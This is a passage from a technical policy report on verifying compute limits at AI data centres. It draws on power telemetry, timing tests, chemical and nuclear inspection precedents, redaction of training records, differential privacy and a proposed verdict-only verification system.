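Public power measurements from several connected servers are scarce. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports the power use of AI workloads on H100 chips at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, measured ten times per second. The researchers published the data so that engineers could plan power supplies for data centres.

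The recordings include fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2 to 16 servers, training an image generator on 1 to 16 servers, and inference with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They contain ten readings per second, which is fast enough to test Kimpson and colleagues' detector at the sampling rates it assumes, but the largest jobs used only 64 chips. The readings came partly from NVML, so they would not show how much of the signal reaches a meter outside the building.

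The data would be less useful for testing whether power reveals the batch size. In the Llama 2 runs, each chip processed one example per step, so the total batch grew only when the researchers added chips. An analyst could not separate the effects of a larger batch from those of a larger cluster. Vercellino and colleagues kept one example per chip to match the benchmark's default, and found that larger batches per chip made training unstable.

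They do cite an earlier experiment in which other researchers trained an image classifier and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on H100 servers and found that larger batches significantly changed both power and energy use. The average power draw, in addition to its rhythm, may therefore help reveal the batch size. But many combinations of model, batch size and software could produce the same average, so an inspector would need comparable runs on similar hardware to interpret it.

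Vercellino and colleagues also report that large cloud companies rarely disclose their facilities' power loads because they consider this information business-sensitive. A company might want to hide how busy its data centres are or how fast they are growing, so this secrecy doesn't prove that the loads reveal training recipes. Operators would probably object to detailed power monitoring even if it revealed nothing about their models.

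### Timing tests

An inspector could also learn how busy a chip is by giving it work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for sites where the inspector trusts neither the chip's own readings nor the computer that controls it. The inspector's system sends the chip a task that includes a random value, so the chip can't compute the answer in advance. The system then checks the answer and measures how long the chip took. A slow answer suggests that the chip was busy with other work.

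Different tasks test different parts of the chip:

- A search for a number that satisfies a mathematical condition occupies many parts of the chip at once.
- A chain of calculations that the chip must do in order shows whether it can work without interruption.
- Large matrix multiplications test the tensor cores.
- A memory test shows whether data is in the chip's own fast memory or somewhere slower.

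Monfared and colleagues say that monitoring must avoid leaking model architectures, training data and application logic. How well timing tests do this would depend largely on how often the inspector runs them. An hourly test would roughly show how busy the chip is but could hardly reveal a six-second training step. Several short tests per second might reveal the step time, because the chip would respond faster whenever it paused to exchange gradients. The memory test could also suggest how much memory the operator's model leaves free, but this estimate would have the same limits as the NVML memory reading.

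Frequent tests would also increase power use and could slow training. Monfared and colleagues write that the search task adds considerable power use and heat, and suggest matrix multiplication as a more efficient alternative. In a large training run, a test on one chip could delay thousands of others, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip.

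## Inspections at chemical and weapons-related sites

Owners of chemical plants and nuclear sites worried about losing secrets to inspectors long before anyone proposed inspecting AI data centres. The treaties that cover these sites rely on managed access, under which a host that shields something from inspectors must help them answer their question another way. Trials at American chemical and propellant plants give some evidence of what inspectors can learn from traces that a site can't easily hide.

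### What the host may hide

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects declared plants. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due in the country and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival.

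The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the rules for these visits, which form Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex. Among other things, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computer systems and turn off devices that show data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's three lists, or the breakdown products of those chemicals
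- have the inspectors pick a set number or percentage of buildings to enter (random selective access)
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas

Random selective access works because the host can't predict the choice. Suppose the inspectors may enter $k$ of a site's $N$ buildings, and $m$ buildings contain something forbidden. If they choose at random, the chance that they enter at least one of those $m$ buildings is

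$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

where $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ buildings out of $N$. With 20 buildings, five visits and one forbidden building, the chance is 25%. With four forbidden buildings, it is about 72%. In both cases the inspectors never see inside the other 15 buildings.

The host must allow as much access as it can within its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. Whenever it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the inspectors' concern by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting them look into a room from the doorway. Because the rule requires only reasonable effort, a host could comply and still leave the inspectors unsure.

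Inspectors must also start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, avoid seeking clearly irrelevant information, and keep no material that turns out to be irrelevant. Citizens of the state that requested the inspection can't join the team, although that state may send an observer. These rules can't prevent inspectors from remembering details they saw, such as a temperature or the layout of a production line.

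There is little evidence of how well the rules work in practice. As of 2020, no state had requested a challenge inspection, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called the procedure "uncharted territory".

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has a similar rule. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), of the Congressional Research Service, write that inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found a large secret weapons programme that annual visits to declared sites had almost completely missed. In 1997 the IAEA's members therefore adopted a model "Additional Protocol", a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access for reasons that include protecting commercially sensitive information. *Additional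 Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a summary from the American nuclear security agency NNSA, lists the IAEA's obligations to arrange managed access on request and protect the state's confidential information.

Under Article 7, these arrangements also must not stop the IAEA from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that a location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This protects inspectors better than the chemical treaty's "reasonable effort" standard. An AI agreement would have to choose between the two, and operators would probably prefer the chemical treaty's.

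In the 1960s, some industrial countries feared that inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would raise their costs and expose their companies' secrets. The United States offered to accept IAEA inspections at its own civilian facilities, to show that the treaty would not put others at a commercial disadvantage. According to the State Department's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the offer was critical in persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

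### What soil samples revealed

States held more than 40 trial inspections at military and civilian sites while negotiating the chemical treaty. The most useful evidence about leaks comes from American exercises described by Ray McGuire, a chemist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. His colleague Kathleen Bailey quoted his paper at a hearing two weeks before the treaty took effect, and her testimony is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

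| Site | Samples | What the analysts could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket propellant plant | Soil and water from within a few metres of the buildings | That the plant made propellant; usually whether it was for strategic or tactical rockets; some key ingredients of classified formulations |
| Three further collections | Wipes from rooms and machinery in one; soil and waste water from just outside buildings in the others | Which materials the site processed, and some details of how |
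| First chemical plant | Not stated | That the plant had made a batch of a certain chemical, at least three weeks after production ended |
| Second chemical plant | Soil and water from outside the buildings | The product, and process details such as intermediates and reducing agents |

The analysts could not work out any exact propellant formulation. To get the classified details in the first two rows, they had to combine several methods, many of which McGuire thought would have no place in a treaty inspection. For the chemical plants, they needed only a gas chromatograph/mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and identifies its compounds, and which OPCW inspectors would also use. McGuire thought the information from the second plant had commercial value, but the information from the first might not have much.

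Bailey argued that managed access could not prevent such leaks, because the analysts had collected their propellant samples without entering a building. But the treaty text weakens her argument, because it requires the perimeter of an inspected site to run at least 10 metres outside any building and gives inspectors a right to sample soil, air and effluent only in a band outside that perimeter. The propellant samples came from closer to the buildings, where the host could negotiate over sampling. Inspectors could still sample residues that drift or flow past the perimeter.

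Even if inspectors analyse a sample only for listed chemicals, it still contains everything else. Bailey said that research at Livermore had found residue in the instruments even after thorough cleaning. To stop anyone from analysing that residue later, a company would have to buy the exposed parts, at about $15,000 per inspection. An inspector could also collect a secret sample on a handkerchief or in a fake pen. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that the Defense Department had developed procedures for escorts to control what inspectors saw on the instruments, but his reply did not address secret samples.

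Bailey presented the treaty as a gift to foreign spies, so she had reason to choose the most alarming results, but the claim that soil holds useful traces doesn't depend on her account. In 2003 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described tests in which its chemists had 15 days to identify the compounds in samples from imaginary inspections. In one scenario, inspectors had taken soil from outside a pesticide plant because it might contain traces of illegal production. Analysts now aim to learn more from a sample than which listed chemicals it contains. OPCW's *TWG on Chemical Forensics End of Mandate Report* (2026) describes doing this by combining chemical analysis with contextual and comparative information. That work is meant for investigations, but it suggests that a sample could in future reveal more than the host expected when it allowed the sampling.

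The Congressional Research Service (2002) reports that American law forbids the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to send samples abroad for analysis and allows the President to block a challenge inspection. Both provisions were meant to protect national security and commercial secrets. They also weaken verification, because inspectors must rely on laboratories in the country they are inspecting and other states could demand the same exceptions.

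### What chemical companies feared

The companies at the 1997 hearing disagreed about the risk, partly because they made different products. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, said someone watching one of its reactors would learn the pressure, temperature, catalyst, reaction time, ingredients and purification method. Dixie made specialty chemicals in small batches, using methods it had developed itself and didn't license. Johnson accepted that a maker of common chemicals such as ethylene had much less to lose, because competitors could buy the same process from an engineering company.

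The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 190 companies, supported the treaty. In 1989 an industry representative, Will Carpenter, had said that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". By 1997 the association's president, Frederick Webber, said this was no longer its position. The association had helped negotiate protections for confidential information and had repeatedly tested the inspection procedures. The protections allowed a plant subject to routine inspections to negotiate in advance what inspectors would see, and made inspectors personally liable for disclosing secrets.

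Bailey answered that such agreements covered only routine visits, and that a spy would prefer a challenge inspection, perhaps of a biotechnology or pharmaceutical company. The president of Sterling Chemicals wrote to the committee that letting foreign inspectors see its process data was unacceptable, but another senior executive there signed the association's letter of support.

This is better evidence of what companies feared than of what they lost, since OPCW inspections had not yet begun. But Johnson's distinction is useful for AI. An operator that trains a standard architecture with published methods is like the ethylene producer, and an inspection would do it almost no harm. An operator that has found a better way to train mixtures of experts is more like Dixie, and could lose its lead over competitors through the same inspection.

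### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

A treaty that limits nuclear warheads creates a harder problem, because the inspector needs to confirm that an object is a real warhead without the host revealing how it is built. Plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons. The gamma-ray energies show which isotopes of plutonium are present, and the neutron count helps determine the amount. The same readings could reveal secret design details.

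*Sharing the Challenges of Nonproliferation* (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 1997) describes American and Russian scientists working together to evaluate neutron and gamma-ray measurements for inspecting each other's sites. It notes that the two countries had different secrecy rules, so one side might be allowed to show a reading that the other had to keep secret. In the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA also worked on measuring equipment with an information barrier.

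An information barrier keeps the readings inside a closed device. The two sides first agree on a test, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium and whether that plutonium is weapons-grade. A detector measures the object, a small computer applies the test, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. The device then erases the readings.

Both sides have to trust this device. The inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green for an empty box, while the host worries that it secretly stores or transmits the readings. Either side would have good reason to reject a device the other had built alone, so the designers keep the electronics simple enough for both to examine. The inspector can check the device with test objects whose contents are known, but a rigged device might work correctly during the test and give false readings afterwards. The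 two sides can therefore build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. A device that has measured a real warhead stays with the host, for much the same reason that Bailey wanted companies to buy back the contaminated instrument parts.

The agreed test also limits what the inspector can find out. A green light shows that the object passed, but a fake could also pass if the two sides chose a poor test. A later section covers proposals to build similar devices for AI sites.

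### How far the comparison with AI sites holds

Chemical residues and AI telemetry are both by-products that carry information about the process that produced them. The soil outside the propellant plant revealed ingredients but not the exact formulation. Similarly, power readings may reveal the step time but not the learning rate. In both cases, measurements can reveal more in combination than they do separately (the mosaic effect), so a host that judges each one on its own will probably underestimate the leak.

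Random selective access would partly carry over to data centers. If an undeclared run occupied 40 of a site's 100 racks, an inspector who checked five at random would have about a 93% chance of reaching at least one of the 40. But it would protect secrets less well than at a chemical plant, where inspectors don't see what is in the buildings they skip. The chips in a training run go through each step together, so detailed telemetry from one rack could reveal the step time of the whole run.

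Other parts of the comparison fail:

A soil sample gives an analyst clues about a process that a competitor would still have to develop, but a configuration file contains the exact settings. An inspector could copy the file, and the operator may never notice.

Chemical inspectors can tell permitted work from forbidden work partly by looking for listed substances. Many of these chemicals also have peaceful uses, so finding one doesn't always prove a violation, but the list lets a host limit the analysis to a short set of possible results. AI inspectors have no such list. A permitted run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a forbidden one of 1.1 × 10^25 could use the same chips, code and settings, and differ only in length. The inspector therefore has to measure how much computation took place, which also gives a clue to the model's size.

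In a chemical plant, computers are usually incidental to what the inspector is checking, so the host can switch off the screens and still show the reactors. At an AI site, the inspector is there to check the computers themselves, so the host would have to try to redact records, hiding some of the information in them while showing the rest.

The chemical batch was detectable three weeks after production ended. A training run leaves no comparable residue in the chips, so once it stops, the inspector depends on records that the operator could have deleted or altered. The 108 hours that the chemical treaty allows before entry would give an operator ample time to tamper with them. The treaty's inspectors also monitor vehicles leaving the site, but an AI operator could send files out over a network. The case for continuous monitoring is therefore stronger for AI training than for chemical production,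 but such monitoring also gives inspectors many more readings from which to infer the training recipe.

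## Redacting and coarsening the records

An operator that must show its records to an inspector can remove parts of them (redaction) or make the remaining values less precise (coarsening). This is useful only if it hides a secret and still lets the inspector answer the compliance question, which here is whether the site ran an undeclared training job above 10^25 FLOP.

Google faced a similar problem when it published 30 days of scheduler records from a cluster of about 11,000 machines. *Obfuscatory obscanturism* (Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein, 2012) explains how the company prepared them, and advises publishers to decide first what readers should be able to do with the data, then to provide the minimum information for that. Google's readers were outside researchers, who could do good work without knowing how many processor cores a job really used. Google therefore divided all resource sizes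 by the largest one and rounded the results, but left the times unchanged. An AI inspector couldn't use chip counts scaled this way, because the compute formula requires the real number. The times, which Google treated as harmless, are another input to that formula.

### Removing fields and replacing names

An operator can remove command lines, working directories and printed output, and the inspector loses almost nothing, since the compute formula uses none of them. Removing them hides the learning rate and the other settings that no one could calculate from the rest of the record. Reiss and colleagues also recommend removing or heavily transforming free text, because sensitive data ends up in technical logs by accident and cleaning the logs takes a long time.

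Removing user and job names hinders the inspector more, because the names help to link the separate jobs that make up a long run. Replacing them with codes can preserve those links without showing the names. Reiss and colleagues describe three ways to produce the codes: numbering the names in random order, scrambling them with a secret key, or encrypting them so that the publisher can recover the originals. Encryption seems best suited to inspections, because the operator could decode a single name if the inspector had a question about that job. Replacing names can be a lot of work on a big system. *Pseudonymization at Scale* (2022) describes large-scale workflows built to do this so that usage data from the Summit supercomputer could be released.

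Codes protect an identity only if the rest of the record isn't distinctive. Reiss and colleagues cite a finding that gender, birth date and postcode are enough to identify about 63% of Americans. They also note that the sizes of a website's responses can identify the site. A run on 16,384 chips for eleven weeks is at least as distinctive, and anyone who had read Meta's paper could identify the model. A record of training an unannounced model would be safer, because outsiders would have nothing to compare it with.

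The same weakness affects network records. LLMPrism, the system that rebuilt training steps from flow records, would work just as well if consistent codes replaced the addresses, as long as the codes still showed which chips share a server. *Toward Trusted Sharing of Network Packet Traces Using Anonymization* (2007) examines how changing a single field affects both privacy and analysis, and leaves combinations of fields for later work. For training records, the combinations matter most. If an operator hides the chip count but shows the chip-hours and the duration, the inspector can calculate the count by dividing the chip-hours by the duration.

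### One training run at four levels of detail

Suppose the inspected site trained Llama 3.1 405B, and the operator has removed all free text from the record. The record still contains the chip count (16,384), the start and end times, the total chip-hours (30.84 million), the size of the finished weights (810 gigabytes) and the list of servers. The inspector assumes a dense model, 400 teraFLOP/s per chip and 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. At the first two levels of detail, the inspector also has power readings for each server.

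| What the operator shows | Parameters | Batch size | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 405 billion | About 16 million tokens | Much of the strategy, if the sequence length is known |
| Checkpoint size and server list removed | 190 to 610 billion | 11 to 34 million tokens if the inspector can find the servers, otherwise unknown | 54 plausible splits |
| Chip-hours within a factor of two, chip count and times removed | 155 to 690 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
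| Only "yes, above 10^25 FLOP" | At least 91 billion | Unknown | Unknown |

Someone with the full record can work out the number of parameters from the checkpoint size. They can also use the server list to find the power readings for that job, and the rhythm of those readings may reveal the batch size.

Removing the checkpoint size does the most to hide the model's size, because the inspector then has to estimate it from the chip-hours. (The range in the table is slightly higher than the 180 to 560 billion calculated earlier because the chip-hours give a higher total than Meta's own figure.) Removing the server list helps much less for such a large job, since the inspector can look for 2,048 servers that all became busy at the start time. There are 54 ways to split 16,384 chips if the degrees of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism are all powers of two and tensor parallelism stays within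 a server of eight chips. The inspector would need the batch size or the traffic to choose between these splits.

At the third level, the operator reports only that the run used between 20 and 40 million chip-hours. This protects the model's size less than one might expect, because the estimate depends on the square root of the compute:

$$\frac{N_{\max}}{N_{\min}} = \sqrt{\frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\min}} \times \frac{r_{\max}}{r_{\min}}}$$

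Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $C$ the compute and $r$ the number of tokens per parameter. With exact chip-hours, the top of the range is √10, or about 3.2, times the bottom. With the band, it is √20, or about 4.5, times the bottom, so a factor of two in the compute widens the range by only √2, or about 1.4. A rival who correctly guessed Meta's ratio of 38.5 tokens per parameter would still put the model between 350 and 500 billion parameters. To widen the range tenfold, the operator would need a band whose top was 100 times its bottom, which would be too wide to check most runs against a limit.

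The chip count has to be removed at this level, because rounding it would not be enough. Many large clusters use powers of two, and the only one between 10,000 and 20,000 is 16,384. Google's scaling method would not help much either. Reiss and colleagues warn that one known value is enough to undo it. If the operator listed each job's chip count as a fraction of the largest, an inspector who knew that a job listed as 0.0625 had used 1,024 chips could work out that the largest had used 16,384.

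The band is still narrow enough to show that this run exceeded the limit of 10^25 FLOP. At 400 teraFLOP/s per chip, a run reaches that limit after about 6.9 million chip-hours, far below the bottom of the band. But a run in a band from 5 to 10 million chip-hours could be above or below the limit, so the two sides should agree to put a band boundary at the limit. They would also have to agree on a utilisation, since H100 chips running at full BF16 speed would reach the limit after only 2.8 million chip-hours.

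A bare "yes" reveals the least. The inspector learns only that a dense model with up to 200 tokens per parameter must have at least 91 billion parameters. But the inspector cannot check the answer, so both sides have to trust whoever or whatever calculated it from the fuller record.

### Adding jobs together and delaying release

An operator could report one total for all its jobs, which would hide its small experiments but not the scale of its largest run. In Kalos, the Shanghai AI Laboratory cluster where pretraining used nearly all the chip time, the total would be a good estimate of the compute spent on pretraining. The total also would not show whether an operator had complied with the limit, because a site that used 30.84 million chip-hours might have trained one model far above it or five permitted models with 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP each.

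Combining only the small jobs would be better. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, jobs on at least 256 chips used more than 96% of the chip time in Kalos. If the same were true of a site with 30.84 million chip-hours, all its smaller jobs together would have used at most 1.2 million, or about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is too little for a forbidden run, so the inspector doesn't need to see these jobs one by one. Combining them would hide the number of trial runs and the bursts of evaluations that follow each checkpoint. If an operator tried to cheat by splitting a forbidden run into small jobs, their total would be suspiciously large.

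Delaying the release of records protects plans more than methods. A learning-rate schedule may still be valuable after six months, but news that a rival has started a huge run loses much of its value once the model is public. Reiss and colleagues doubt that delay is enough to protect unreleased products, because some remain secret for years and records held back that long would be badly out of date.

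Delay also limits what an inspector can do. At 400 teraFLOP/s per chip, a run on 16,384 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days. Llama's chip-hours correspond to about 78 days on that many chips, so an inspector who received each record 90 days late could punish a violation but not stop it. The operator could also alter the record during the delay. To guard against this, the operator could hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of the record as soon as the job ended. The fingerprint would not reveal the record's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them later.

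### Averaging power readings

Averaging smooths out fast changes in power. For a regular rhythm with frequency $f$, the share that remains after averaging over $\tau$ seconds is

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|$$

Kimpson and colleagues used this formula in their simulated facility meter and tested how averaging affects the detection of training at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table compares their results with the rhythm that remains after averaging for a run with one-second steps and for Llama's six-second steps.

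| Averaging time | One-second rhythm remaining | Six-second rhythm remaining | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 99% | 94% |
| 1 second | 0% | 95% | 32% |
| 7 seconds | 0% | 14% | Not tested |
| 60 seconds | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

No setting lets this detector identify training while hiding the step time, because it identifies training by the regular timing of the steps. Averaging over one second would be a particularly bad compromise, because the detector would miss most of the simulated runs but an inspector could still read the step time of a run like Llama's. The operator and inspector would also need to know roughly how long the steps were to choose an averaging time that hid them, so the choice itself would leak information.

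Operators can easily provide power readings averaged over several seconds, because some already calculate them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. Its control software measures power every second and averages the readings over seven seconds, so that it doesn't slow the chips in response to surges too brief to trip a circuit breaker. An inspector who received only these averages would learn how busy the site was and could roughly bound the amount of computation, but probably couldn't identify training by the rhythm of its power use.

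A half-second average is a useful setting if the operator mainly wants to protect the model's architecture. By the earlier estimate, the forward pass through one of Llama's layers takes about 16 milliseconds, so the average covers about 30 such passes and hides the individual layers. Kimpson and colleagues' detector still works at this setting. However, the averaged readings still reveal the step time, and with it the product of model size and batch size. They also show the average power level, which may have helped the *Energon* study to recognise known models from seven readings per second.

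Short samples might also protect the step time. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier was 98.15% accurate with five seconds of chip telemetry, almost the same as with thirty. It works on such short samples partly because it also uses average power and utilisation. An inspector could therefore take five seconds of readings at a random moment each hour. Each sample would be shorter than one of Llama's six-second steps, so no single sample would reveal the step time. But five seconds would cover several steps of a faster run, and an inspector with precise timestamps might be able to work out the step time by combining many samples. Someone would have to test the idea on a large cluster before an agreement relied on it.

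Operators could also withhold the most revealing readings. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that chip makers show power and temperature only to administrators, and give other users only measures such as utilisation and memory use. They proposed this as a defence against other tenants, but an inspector given the same reduced set would lack two of the nine readings used by Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. Neither study measured how that would affect the classifier's accuracy.

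### Power smoothing installed for the grid

An operator might hide the rhythm of training unintentionally, by smoothing its power draw to protect the electricity grid. In a large run, the drop in power at the end of each training step can disturb the grid. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that some new data centre projects have been refused permission because of this instability. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites recommendations that would limit the size of these swings as a condition of connecting to the grid.

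Engineers have proposed several ways to smooth the power load. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) combines batteries for slow changes with supercapacitors for fast ones. *EasyRider* puts energy storage in each rack's power supply and spreads millisecond jumps in power over thirty seconds or more. Ardestani and colleagues report that a software smoother completely removed the power pulses caused by training on one very large cluster.

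Smoothing of this kind would stop a meter on the facility's power supply from revealing the step time, but the inspector could no longer use that meter to detect training. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the energy storage and the chips, where the load is still uneven. A meter on the storage itself would also work, because a battery that evens out the steps has to charge and discharge in time with them.

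If the storage is inside the racks, as in *EasyRider*, the inspector's meter has to move closer to the chips, where it could record more detail than the data center operator wants to reveal. Equipment installed to satisfy the grid operator could therefore make inspections more intrusive. If software keeps the chips' own power steady, moving the meter may not help.

Smoothing can also distort estimates of compute based on energy use. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a "power burner" mode in NVIDIA's firmware, which manages the fall in power when a job ends. If the chips use energy in this mode without doing useful calculations, an inspector who attributed all the energy to training would overestimate the compute.

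### Random noise and differential privacy

Another way to make a record less precise is to add a random amount to each value. Differential privacy is the best-known method for deciding how much noise is needed. A procedure $M$ that adds randomness to its output is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for any set of possible outputs $S$,

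$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

When ε is small, the output is almost equally likely with or without any particular record, so a reader can learn very little about whether that record was included. This works well for a survey of thousands of people, because one person's answers barely change the overall result.

The single run that an AI site wants to keep secret may be the one the inspector has to find. Let $D$ be the site's records with an undeclared run and $D'$ the same records without it. If the inspector's test raises a false alarm 1% of the time, the inequality limits the chance of detecting the run to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times 1%, which is only 2.7% when ε is 1. For the inspector to detect the run 90% of the time, ε must be at least 4.5, and some outputs must then be about 90 times as likely with the run as without it. No choice of noise can avoid this,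 because the noise would have to hide whether the run took place while still letting the inspector find out.

Differential privacy usually adds noise in proportion to the largest effect that one record can have on the total. If a single run can use 30.84 million chip-hours and the privacy parameter ε is 1, the reported total will be wrong by that same amount on average, which is more than four times the amount needed to reach the limit.

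Differential privacy could do more for small jobs. Kalos ran about 18,600 evaluations, so an operator could report the count with an average error of ten and still be close to the total. With the usual method, that corresponds to an ε of 0.1 for each job. But the ε for a burst of 60 evaluations, about as many as each checkpoint received, would be 6, which gives very little protection. An inspector enforcing a compute limit doesn't need the count, so leaving it out would be simpler and safer.

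### When operators hide too much

An operator is harmed by every secret it loses and gains little from giving inspectors a clear record, so it has an incentive to redact too much. Reiss and colleagues quote one explanation, that companies rarely release records of their storage systems because the system managers "saw no point in releasing such traces". In an inspection the operator can't refuse, but it could provide so little that the inspector can't reach a conclusion. An operator that has broken the rule has even more reason to do this, especially if honest operators also redact heavily, because its own gaps then don't stand out.

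An agreement could reduce the problem by listing in advance which fields an operator must show and how precisely. It could also let inspectors assume the worst about missing information. Suppose an operator reports a run of 5 million chip-hours on H100 chips and withholds the utilisation. At 400 teraFLOP/s per chip, the run would have used 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and stayed within the limit. At the chips' peak BF16 speed, it would have used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeded it. If inspectors assumed the peak speed, the operator would have good reason to disclose the real one. However, honest operators with runs just below the limit would have to reveal the most.

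Inspectors could also ask to see a random sample of the original records, on the operator's premises, to check that the redacted versions are accurate. Choosing random chip-hours and opening the jobs they belong to would work much better than choosing jobs with equal probability, because most jobs are tiny. If a site used 30.84 million chip-hours and a forbidden run accounted for 6.9 million of them, ten randomly chosen chip-hours would have about a 92% chance of finding the run. In a log with 20,000 jobs, opening 300 jobs at random would have only a 1.5% chance of finding one particular run.

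A dishonest operator could still delete the run from the log. The inspector should therefore pick chips from the hardware inventory and ask the operator which job each one was running at times the inspector chooses. If the operator falsely claimed that a chip was idle, power readings might reveal it.

This kind of sampling would nearly always select the operator's largest run, which is often the one the operator most wants to protect. The inspector would need to see only the chip count, times and job code in the original record, so the operator could keep the command line and checkpoint size covered.

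## Systems that give the inspector only a verdict

An inspector can work backwards from the numbers in even a heavily redacted record, so some researchers have designed systems in which the records never leave the operator's building. Machines check the records there, and the inspector receives little more than "compliant" or "not compliant". The most detailed design is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, though nobody has built the whole system. The design assumes that the operator and the inspector are rival states with the best hackers in the world, so neither will trust a chip that the other supplied.

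### What a commitment does

The design relies on cryptographic commitments, like the fingerprint suggested earlier for records that an operator releases late. The operator runs a file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number, often 256 bits. Anyone with the file can calculate its hash, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file or find another file with the same hash. An inspector can therefore hold the hash for months without being able to read the file. If the operator later has to produce the file, hashing it again shows whether it has changed.

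A hash hides a file only if nobody can guess the contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers a chatbot that sends its answer one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, an inspector could hash every possible one-token message and find the one that matches. One specialised chip could try about 5 × 10^20 messages in a month, enough to guess most plausible sequences of fewer than seven tokens. The paper recommends sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 network packets together.

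Training settings would be even easier to guess. If an operator committed to its peak learning rate on its own, an inspector could hash every plausible value in a fraction of a second. The standard remedy is to add a long random number before hashing:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the message, $r$ the random number, $H$ the hash function and $c$ the commitment. The operator keeps $r$ secret until the check, so the inspector cannot test guesses at $m$ against $c$ before then.

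### From the network cable to the verdict

In Cankaya's design, the operator's chips sit inside a guarded perimeter. Recording runs all the time:

1. A network tap on every cable out of the perimeter copies the traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets and sends the inspector only the signed hashes. It doesn't interpret the contents, and it sends no timestamps, because a rigged tap could hide data in their last digits.
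3. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own records, to check that nothing else went out.
4. The operator keeps the plain traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of traffic was.

The checking can happen much later:

5. The inspector picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link into a closed room in the operator's data centre.
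6. The operator feeds in the matching plain records, the manifest entries and whatever the machines need to repeat the computation.
7. At least three machines separately check the records against the hashes, repeat the computation and compare it with the rule.
8. If all the machines reach the same result, it leaves the room, and both sides receive it. If they don't, nothing leaves.

The operator trusts one machine in the room, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the third, so no machine needs the trust of both sides. If someone has rigged one to give a false verdict, its result should differ from the others. The two sides need to agree only about simple optical parts, such as splitters made of fused glass fibre, which they can examine under a microscope. This avoids the need for electronics that both sides trust, which has troubled the designers of nuclear information barriers.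 According to Cankaya, three decades of work on such electronics has produced nothing beyond extremely simple chips.

Repeating an AI computation takes fast chips, which are far too complex for anyone to guarantee that they can be trusted. Each party therefore uses a small, simple machine to supervise them. This machine gives the fast chips the inputs but not the output the operator claimed, then compares the two outputs itself. A rigged chip can't fake a match without the claimed output.

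The operator's secrets enter the room at step 6. Repeating a computation exactly requires the same type of chip, weights, parallelism strategy, batch size and software versions, including any custom routines. Repeating a training step would also require the training data, the learning rate and the optimizer's values. The operator therefore hands over nearly its whole training recipe and relies on the room to keep it secret.

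### How much of it exists

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, which Cankaya co-wrote, specifies the recording device. Besides hashing the traffic, the device overwrites unused parts of each packet and forwards packets at fixed times, so that the operator can't hide messages in the unused space or the timing. The paper describes the proposal as "conceptual for now". The only working version is a Python simulation that handles about 39 megabits per second. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips answering users would send about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times what the simulation handles.

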